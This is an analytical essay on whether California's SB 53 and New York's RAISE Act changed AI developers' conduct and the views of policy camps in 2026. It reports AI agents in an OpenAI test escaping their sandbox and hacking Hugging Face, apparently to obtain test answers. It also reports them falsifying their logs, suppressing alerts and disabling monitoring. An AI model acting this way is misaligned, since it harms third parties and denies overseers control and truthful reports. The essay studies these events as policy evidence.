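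Climate policy shows how a lack of national support can keep the United States out of a treaty. In 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining the kind of agreement that became the Kyoto Protocol. The United States signed the protocol anyway but never ratified it. Other governments had good reason to give that vote more weight than any environmental law in California.

The same problem makes SB 53 and the RAISE Act weak evidence of American commitment. In September 2026, President Trump, who had already issued an order against state AI laws, rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). That April, at a forum MIRI described to its supporters, Senator Bernie Sanders had said the Senate had held no serious discussion of the threat. A foreign diplomat could infer from the state laws that American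 companies will put up with some regulation, but not that Washington would let inspectors into a data centre.

International talks on AI became more frequent in 2026. In about six weeks that summer, G7 leaders met AI executives at Évian and the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. But the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the two countries MIRI's draft depends on were moving further apart.

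Domestic rules might still help by changing domestic politics. Tegmark told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that he would start with child safety because it was popular and winnable. Once lawmakers accepted that AI companies should meet safety standards like other industries, they could add rules on bioweapons and then on systems able to overthrow a government. This plan rests on a hope about how legislators will behave, and the record of the state laws so far gives that hope only mixed support.

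### The call by heads of state

The closest thing to an international response came on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, and a few foreign ministers. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries the next day, and Aguirre gave 22. The statement remained open to new signatories, which may explain some of the difference. The Finnish list includes neither the United States nor China.

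The leaders say that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, but they do not ask for a halt. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". MIRI's draft goes further and would forbid companies from crossing such thresholds.

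The statement does not mention SB 53, the RAISE Act or any other US state law. Its requests for transparent safety protocols and incident reports resemble parts of those laws, but AI companies had promised to publish safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024, before either law existed. Its requests for mandatory testing and independent evaluation go beyond both laws. The leaders say they are concerned because AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, which seems to refer to the July attack on Hugging Face.

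The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a follow-up in November, commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It names the Seoul commitments, the G7's Hiroshima process, the Évian meeting and the September statement among the efforts that laid the groundwork. It lists no American state law among them, but it promises to build on "existing frameworks", which could include those that companies publish under SB 53.

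The Future of Life Institute's responses that September did not mention the state laws either. In one, Aguirre wanted every country to require a licence before a company develops or releases a system, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and bar companies from its market if they fail basic safety requirements. He thought governments should pass these domestic laws at once instead of waiting for a treaty. But his licensing requirement, unlike a duty to publish, would let regulators stop a company from developing or releasing a system.

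The state laws' sponsors had by then made their own appeal for a slowdown. On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the leading AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. Wiener and the two sponsors of Illinois's law also signed. The signatories wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They did not intend the framework to replace state, federal or international measures.

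Bores and colleagues did not propose using their own laws to enforce such a pact. SB 53 could help a little, but only if developers wrote their pacing promises into their safety frameworks, and they would remain free to rewrite those frameworks.

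## Have the laws changed what developers do?

Only California's law has a record worth examining. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, while New York's amended RAISE Act starts a year later. Developers have had no New York rules to follow, apart from the week or so in March when the Act's earlier text was nominally in force.

Journalists and campaigners have looked closely at OpenAI's first year under SB 53. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI may have behaved differently, so OpenAI's record shows only how one developer acted under the law.

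### What OpenAI published

OpenAI began the year with a voluntary safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which rates models by how much harm their abilities could do. In May 2026 it published a second, the Frontier Governance Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the policy that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier would require certain precautions.

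On paper, this went further than the older Preparedness Framework, which has no assessment for loss of control, according to the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. SB 53 counts a model's escape from human control as a catastrophic risk, so the law may have prompted the addition. The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI agreed to sign in 2025, is at least as likely an explanation. It lists the same four risks, including harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not mention.

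The new promises had little visible effect on OpenAI's releases. The company released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but Forlini found no tiers in any of their system cards. OpenAI had rated the models under its older framework. It told Fortune that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer one explains how its practices match legal requirements. OpenAI seems to have written the newer framework mainly for regulators.

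Readers can still learn something about loss of control from the system cards, even without a tier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on alignment, including "honeypot" tests that tempt a model to misbehave. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI expanded its account of the tests' limits and warned that the absence of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. But OpenAI had been issuing system cards since 2023, before any state required them. Wiener's office had said that SB 53 "codifies" voluntary commitments, so there was little reason to expect the cards' content to change much.

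The summaries of risk from internal use add more to what companies did voluntarily. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish those assessments, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis. Companies now send confidential summaries to the state, and outsiders cannot tell whether having to do so has made any company more careful.

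### Two accusations against OpenAI

The Midas Project first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for such models, in case they deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

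OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the Midas Project had misread it. The company said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this in the model's safety report, and its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. However, the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

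Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". He thought OpenAI should have admitted that it hadn't followed its plan, or changed the plan before the release. SB 53 lets developers rewrite their own frameworks, so OpenAI could have avoided the dispute with a short amendment. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the apparent violation "especially embarrassing" because the law asks for so little.

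In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three violations that year, this time over the missing loss-of-control assessments. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. This accusation looks harder to answer because it does not depend on one disputed phrase. OpenAI might argue that it assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires a large developer to summarise its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model.

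Neither accusation appears to have led to a penalty under SB 53. In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. ARI had warned that enforcement would rely partly on whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had weakened their protection.

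The accusations give incrementalists some support. A small nonprofit could compare OpenAI's promises with its releases because the company had published both, and SB 53 made breaking a promise a possible violation. But Wiener had expected public criticism to keep companies honest, and the criticism in February did not stop OpenAI from publishing a new framework in May and then leaving out the tiers.

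### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It switched off the filters that normally prevent them from carrying out cyberattacks and ran the test in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. AI agents running on the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

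SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that in most cases the law requires a report only if there is actual harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that legislators never meant the law to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

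The duty to report dangerously deceptive models might still apply, because the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs. The law's exception for evaluations covers tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking. However, if the agency that receives the reports interprets the law narrowly, a company has little reason to interpret it more broadly.

California lawmakers had narrowed the reporting duty shortly before they passed the bill. According to the Assembly analysis, they limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying. New York's original text, which included critical failures of safety controls, would probably have covered the July attack, but lawmakers had replaced it four months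 before the attack.

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their AI systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. The table shows how some of the main facts about OpenAI became public.

| What became public | How |
|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible |
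| The hijacking of a German website by OpenAI agents in May | Reuters reported it in September |
| More than 80 losses of control during OpenAI's tests | OpenAI admitted them to the Attorney General's office, which described them in its lawsuit |
| The missing loss-of-control tiers | The Midas Project compared OpenAI's framework with its system cards |

SB 53 helped only with the last of these.

OpenAI let outsiders investigate the July attack, but set limits on the investigation. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, though OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. Calvin thought they had done a good job, but said they had hardly discussed OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

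The attack seems to have changed OpenAI's behaviour more than the law had. The company set up more isolated test environments, restricted internet access and added monitoring. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release for two weeks. This method trains a model by rewarding good results. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. SB 53 did not require these pauses. In August, OpenAI also became the first major developer to ask for changes to SB 53 when it requested that the law be toughened.

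### What each camp made of the incident

The law's sponsors used the attack mainly to argue that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. In July, Wiener had told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law but that the work was not finished. By September, he was telling Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident and that people who had dismissed its supporters' fears as science fiction were wrong. Bores agreed that the veto had been a mistake. Calvin said SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and required companies to take more precautions against losing control of their models.

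Wiener is probably right about reporting. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model acting autonomously, or a critical failure of its controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of severe harm. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack, since OpenAI believed its test environment was secure.

Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Ro Khanna, one of eight members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, did not regret doing so and wanted a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning instead. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed better reporting of serious incidents among California's needs.

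Among halt advocates, the Future of Life Institute treated the attack as closer to a crime than to a gap in reporting rules. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry, who leads the institute's work on AI and national security, to imagine a foreign state doing the same thing deliberately. Chaudhry said people would probably call it "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage" and that it would eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions.

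The institute had also just published an edition of its AI Safety Index, which rates nine companies. It found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain dangers. SB 53 lets companies do this if they do it openly. Anthropic had argued in 2025 that a legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures. That duty has survived, but it has not preserved the promises most relevant to a halt. Dickens, who expected companies to drop commitments when they became inconvenient, predicted this better.

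Dickens had also hoped that weak laws would make a warning shot easier to notice. OpenAI called the July attack a potential "warning shot" for loss of control, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). But people noticed it because Hugging Face caught the intruders and OpenAI then explained what had happened.

Some responses fell between the two camps. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for slower development. Wiener had signed the legislators' call for coordinated pacing but did not ask for a full pause. He told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", since anyone can already download and alter many AI models, often ones developed abroad. A halt advocate could reply that those models are less capable than the ones a treaty would stop companies from building.

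### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on 30 September, and sued the company on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. Bonta says the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and had missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later.

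The complaint's caption and news reports cite the same two laws, both much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other law allows lawsuits over a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. SB 53 could still play a role, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over conduct that another statute makes unlawful. Bonta also claims that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and made misleading statements about safety, which resembles conduct that SB 53 prohibits. SB 53's reporting duty is a less likely basis for the suit, at least over the July attack, because a state official had already said that the attack fell below the threshold.

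The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them, and end the nuisance. The penalty for each violation is smaller, at $2,500 for each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both, the total would be about $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could instead count violations by the number of people OpenAI misled, which might produce a far larger total.

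A court order might matter more to halt advocates than any fine, because SB 53 cannot stop a training run or an internal test. If a judge found OpenAI's testing to be a public nuisance, an order could restrict how the company tests or even trains its models. But it would bind only OpenAI, and the complaint seeks safer development, not an end to it. Bonta writes that AI has great potential if companies build it safely, a view most incrementalists would share. Yet the complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

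OpenAI answered that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the Attorney General's office (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). But Bonta says in the complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

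### Do penalties for false statements make companies say less?

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* feared that these penalties would make companies say less about catastrophic risk. In one of several replies, a participant pointed to the exception for good-faith statements and guessed that a prosecutor would struggle to prove bad faith in court. The commenter answered that saying nothing was probably even safer, especially for someone whose honest view differed from the prevailing one.

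The summary's author, tlevin, replied mainly that the law also compels disclosure, and added that a penalty for lying in the required documents does more good than harm if those documents have to be detailed. The commenter accepted the reply as relevant to the law as a whole, but not to statements that companies have no duty to make. Someone else remarked that companies already had reasons to keep quiet, and was told that an incentive can always become stronger.

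OpenAI spoke openly about AI risks in 2026. On the day of Astra's release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, told the Guardian to expect "ongoing, persistent" attacks from AI systems, and Altman called for governments to help arrange an international slowdown. Some of this candour may be good for business. A Business Insider writer noted that OpenAI could advertise the power of its unreleased models and also take credit for slowing them down.

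The company was less open about its failures. According to Xinhua, it had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control that it admitted to Bonta's office. The penalty for false statements is a poor explanation for this partial silence, because an accurate incident report would not break that rule and companies have always had commercial reasons to hide embarrassing mistakes.

Bonta's lawsuit could discourage openness more than SB 53 does. It relies partly on OpenAI's disclosures, including an October report that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Cautious lawyers at other companies might decide it is safer not to publish such reports. But the lawsuit also uses a California law much older than SB 53 to accuse OpenAI of misleading the public, so companies that made false claims about safety were already at risk. SB 53 can have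 added only part of the incentive that worried the commenter.

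## Did either camp change its mind?

By the autumn of 2026, several people who had defended disclosure laws a year earlier were calling for AI development to slow down. They may have changed their demands without changing their beliefs, and a change in either could have had causes unrelated to SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

A person or group counts as having updated on the laws if they say the laws made them more or less confident in a claim, such as that lawmaking in steps can produce adequate rules. They also count if they change their demands or move their staff and money to other work, and give the laws as the reason. A halt advocate who wrote that SB 53 made a treaty look less necessary would qualify, and so would an incrementalist who gave up on state legislatures after New York dropped its bar on unsafe releases.

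This test will miss people who were influenced by the laws but didn't say so. A looser test would credit the laws with changes caused by other events after September 2025. Enthusiasm for a law doesn't count as a change of mind either. The Future of Life Institute was angry when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and delighted when he signed SB 53, but it asked for stronger rules both times.

### Why one law can fit both views

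An invented example shows how much a disclosure law should move anyone. None of the numbers come from either camp.

Suppose someone is 30 per cent confident that step-by-step lawmaking will eventually produce adequate rules for frontier AI. If it will, a disclosure law is a natural early step, and they give one a 70 per cent chance of passing. They give it a 60 per cent chance even if the legislature will never go further, because such a law costs companies little and lets politicians say they have acted.

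Imagine 100 possible worlds. Lawmaking works in 30 of them, and a disclosure law passes in 21 of those. It also passes in 42 of the 70 worlds where lawmaking fails. Once the law has passed, the person must be in one of the 63 worlds where it passes, and lawmaking works in 21 of them. Their confidence that lawmaking works should therefore rise from 30 to 33 per cent.

A later law that imposed real limits, for example by letting officials block a dangerous release, would be much better evidence. Suppose it has a 30 per cent chance of passing if step-by-step lawmaking works and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. Its passage would raise the person's confidence that step-by-step lawmaking works from 33 to 60 per cent. This law is less likely to pass than the disclosure law in either case, but it is three times as likely to pass if step-by-step lawmaking works than if it doesn't, while the disclosure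 law is only about 1.2 times as likely.

People who start far apart will stay far apart, even if they use the same estimates. Someone who began at 5 per cent would reach about 6 per cent after the disclosure law and then 16 per cent after the stronger one. Someone who began at 70 per cent would reach 73 and then 89 per cent. Both would have reasoned correctly, and both could truthfully say that events fit what they had believed from the start.

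By the same calculation, the first person's confidence should have fallen from 30 to 24 per cent if the disclosure law had failed. If it passed but the stronger law never followed, their confidence should fall from 33 to 28 per cent. Anyone who would have treated a second veto as proof that legislatures are hopeless has to count the signing as some evidence against that view.

Whether the event supports the incrementalists also depends on how we describe it. If we say only that California passed an AI safety law, it slightly favours them. If we add that California first took out the audits, the event might be more likely in a world where lawmaking stalls, and in that case it should lower confidence in their view. MIRI had predicted this kind of narrowing in 2024.

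### Statements before and after

In its June 2026 update, MIRI dated its current work to its "strategy pivot in 2024" and described its message as "the need for a global halt". Nothing in the update suggests that the state laws had made a halt seem more or less necessary. MIRI did change its methods a little when it launched its news channel, AI StopWatch, but not because of the laws. It reasoned that readers new to extinction risk might be more willing to listen if they first saw MIRI's views on other subjects. MIRI does not seem to have published an opinion of the laws themselves, so it is unclear whether its opinion changed.

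The Future of Life Institute wanted binding rules before SB 53 and wanted more of them afterwards. Even when celebrating the signing, it wrote that "more work remains" (Future of Life Institute). During 2026 it took on new work, and its newsletter index lists a litigation hub, a global governance hub and an assembly in Washington (Future of Life Institute). By November it was mainly demanding a stop to recursive self-improvement. It justified this demand by pointing to what the companies were doing, and its view of state laws stayed the same.

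Anthropic openly changed its demands. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it praised the bill for avoiding "prescriptive technical mandates". In January 2026, after both governors had signed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still wrote that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). By June he wanted to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation". His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory third-party testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under the proposal, the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

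Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed the important ones. Anthropic had learned this from its own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95 per cent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks weren't covered at all. Statutes are also much harder to rewrite than company policies, so "the right approach at that time was transparency". He changed his position because "now the risks are clearly here". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed Washington that April.

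Anthropic meets half of the test, because it changed its demand, but not in response to anything the laws had done. It may not have changed its mind about lawmaking either. In 2025 it described disclosure as an interim measure that would show whether more regulation was needed, and a year later it decided that more was needed.

OpenAI comes closest to passing the test, because it cited the laws as a reason for a new demand. In August 2025 it asked Newsom not to duplicate rules that companies already faced, and it did not endorse SB 53. By June 2026 it was asking Congress for yearly audits and federal evaluations before release, and it called the laws in California, New York and Illinois a "meaningful consensus" to build on. But OpenAI cited the laws as evidence of what Congress could agree on, and never said they had made AI safer. Its later demands had other causes. It wanted Congress to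 override the state laws, and a single national standard became more valuable to the company as more states passed them.

The legislators who wrote the laws may have changed their minds the most. In 2025 Wiener, Bores and Gounardes defended disclosure and safety plans as a sensible beginning. In their September 2026 call for coordinated pacing, they wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They still supported their laws, but they no longer seemed to think lawmaking could keep up with AI.

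Two policy groups changed less. Scott Singer helped write California's 2025 working group report and led the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 guide to SB 53. Both documents recommend gathering evidence and checking companies' claims, though the guide is more urgent and cites dangers that are no longer hypothetical. ARI opposed copying SB 53 into federal law in November 2025 and, as Transformer reported, opposed the Great American AI Act in June 2026. ARI's detailed criticism came after Newsom signed SB 53, so it is hard to tell whether the group had expected more from the law before then.

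| | Before SB 53 | Afterwards | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | A global halt | A global halt | Unchanged on a halt; unclear on the laws | It dates its goal to a "strategy pivot in 2024" |
| Future of Life Institute | Binding rules at every level of government | The same, plus bans on superintelligence and self-improving AI | Unchanged on the laws | After SB 53, "more work remains" |
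| Anthropic | Disclosure first | Mandatory testing, with power to block a release | Changed | "now the risks are clearly here" |
| OpenAI | No duplicate state rules | Federal audits and evaluations, then agreed limits on capability | Changed | The state laws' "meaningful consensus" in June; incidents and fear of losing control later |
| The laws' sponsors | Disclosure and safety plans | Those laws, plus coordinated pacing | Changed | AI will probably advance faster than governments can act |
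| Singer and colleagues | Gather evidence, then regulate | The same, but sooner | Unchanged | Once hypothetical risks are now documented |
| ARI | No detailed statement on SB 53 | Stronger federal rules that don't override the states | Unclear | Without audits, nobody checks whether companies keep their promises |

### The companies start talking about slowing down

The largest shift in 2026 was in what AI companies were willing to say about how fast they were developing AI. None had asked for a slowdown during the SB 53 debate.

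On 4 June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued for the ability to slow or briefly pause frontier development, citing recursive self-improvement. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase that May, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It admitted that the second figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. It also asked Claude what to do next at 129 moments when a human researcher had led a project off course. A separate copy of Claude, acting as judge, preferred the best available model's suggestion to the researcher's decision 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. When the researcher's decision had been good, the model did better only about 20 per cent of the time.

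Anthropic attached strict conditions to a pause. Several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same terms, and each would need to verify that the others had done so. Anthropic pointed out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Somebody would also have to decide what starts a pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes. Anthropic thought stopping alone would accomplish much less, because another company would take the lead. It expected to slow down or pause if such a system existed and other leading developers did the same.

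In late July, employees of the leading companies made a similar request in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives and wanted the US government to help build the tools a slowdown would need. Someone can support building those tools without wanting to use them yet. OpenAI backed the appeal as a company. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, it said that AI might at some point speed up its own development so much that the world would have to pace it.

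Amodei (2026) went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and that "two things have convinced me". The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mostly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

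This is the clearest statement of a changed mind by any leading figure in the debate, and Amodei does not credit the laws for it. He also insisted that earlier calls for a pause had been wrong. He said a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because models were then too simple for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, and compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, so an extra year or two would now be valuable. Halt advocates could answer that a pause in 2023 might also have given people time to build the verification systems that Anthropic now says are missing, and that this work could have started without capable models.

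Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with governments helping where the law might hinder this. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei specified that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

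OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was also calling for slowdowns and common safety standards that September, according to Outlook Business. In November he proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and wait to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, describes these as limits for the whole industry. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores. He admitted that they would help competitors, but thought this mattered less than "the urgency of establishing shared safety measures across the industry", as quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

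OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea on 30 November. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out their two principles. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if they did not.

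This is close in form to the Future of Life Institute's request a year earlier that no one build superintelligence until it can be shown to be safe. The large difference is that the institute wanted broad scientific consensus and strong public support, while Altman and Brockman did not say who would decide whether it is safe.

In Anthropic's reply of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that pretraining loss, essentially the same measure as perplexity, has three drawbacks as a limit. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists them. Loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning later in training. Developers can change the figure by adjusting their training or the test format. A cap on loss would also push them towards reinforcement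 learning, which could be more dangerous.

The data in that summary illustrate the first problem. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, better than the 0.902 of its o3 model, yet o3 scored higher on Anthropic's index of capabilities, 149 to 137. A limit set between those two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan wanted to combine several measures, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

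Kaplan objected to the method of measurement but supported the aim of avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight. By December, senior people at two of the leading companies agreed that developers should accept some limit on their progress and were arguing about how to measure it. In 2025, the same companies had been discussing what they should have to publish.

### Did the laws cause the shift?

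The dates suggest that the laws did not change either camp's mind. Both governors had signed by the end of December 2025, and California's law took effect on 1 January. Amodei was still recommending transparency first at the end of January. His demands changed after Mythos in April and again after the July break-in. In August, Mowshowitz observed in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people had become far more alarmed as they learned the details, including that OpenAI's models had shared an unofficial message board for months during training.

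The break-in does not explain everything, since Anthropic made its June statement weeks earlier. Mowshowitz thought the case for the employees' appeal had been sound before anyone knew about Hugging Face, though he believed the news should affect people's views. Growing evidence that AI was speeding up AI research is the only cause present throughout, from Anthropic's figures in June to Kaplan's reply in December.

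The companies also influenced one another. Pachocki cited Amodei's September essay when he called for shared measures, and Kaplan said he was publishing Anthropic's loss curve in response to Pachocki. Each disclosure made the next one easier, since a company gives away less of an advantage if a competitor has already revealed its position. Neither state's law required either company to publish these figures.

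Amodei recalled that transparency under SB 53 was meant to produce evidence for "smart legislation" once the risks became clearer. Stronger proposals did follow, but the evidence he relied on came from Anthropic's own model and, later, from an attack that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report. He cited nothing from the incident reports or risk summaries that the law requires, which is awkward for the theory behind it. According to the AI policy commentator Dave Kasten, quoted by Transformer, Anthropic used Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew of it.

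In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures on the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. It introduced them by saying that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs" (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). California's transparency law had then been in force for more than eight months, so Anthropic's statement suggests that the public had learned little from it. The remark does not show that anyone was breaking the law, because much of the information the law requires about internal use goes to the state in confidence.

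The laws did change some demands, mostly because they fell short. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 because the break-in had exposed a gap, and Wiener became more willing to say that SB 1047 would have been the better law. Both learned from how SB 53 worked in practice that it needed repair, which is a narrower conclusion than saying that incremental lawmaking had failed.

Public opinion may also have mattered. Amodei wrote that a "remarkable public backlash against unregulated approaches to AI" had made policymakers unusually willing to act. A company that expects strict rules has a commercial reason to propose its own version early, whatever it believes about the danger.

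### Were they right to stand still?

MIRI can reasonably defend not reacting to SB 53, because it expected legislatures to pass weak compromises and California passed one. In the invented example, an event that someone thought fairly likely whichever view was right shifts their belief by only a few percentage points. A group in that position would be wrong to announce that it had changed its mind.

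Incrementalists can use the same defence. They had expected a narrower bill to succeed where SB 1047 had failed, and it did, so they had no reason to become much more confident either. But neither camp published a probability in advance, and without one almost any outcome can look expected afterwards. MIRI said it feared that "most" bills would be ground down, which is more than many groups commit themselves to, but it never said how likely it thought California was to pass a disclosure law in 2025.

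The defence also covers less of what happened in 2026 than in 2025. Illinois required audits, which SB 53's sponsors had failed to keep in their bill, and members of both parties introduced a federal bill that would let the government stop a release. On the example's assumptions, a law giving the government that power would be much stronger evidence for step-by-step lawmaking than SB 53. Congress hasn't passed the bill, so halt advocates need not change their minds much yet. But anyone who thought in 2024 that legislators would never seriously consider such a power should have changed their mind a little.

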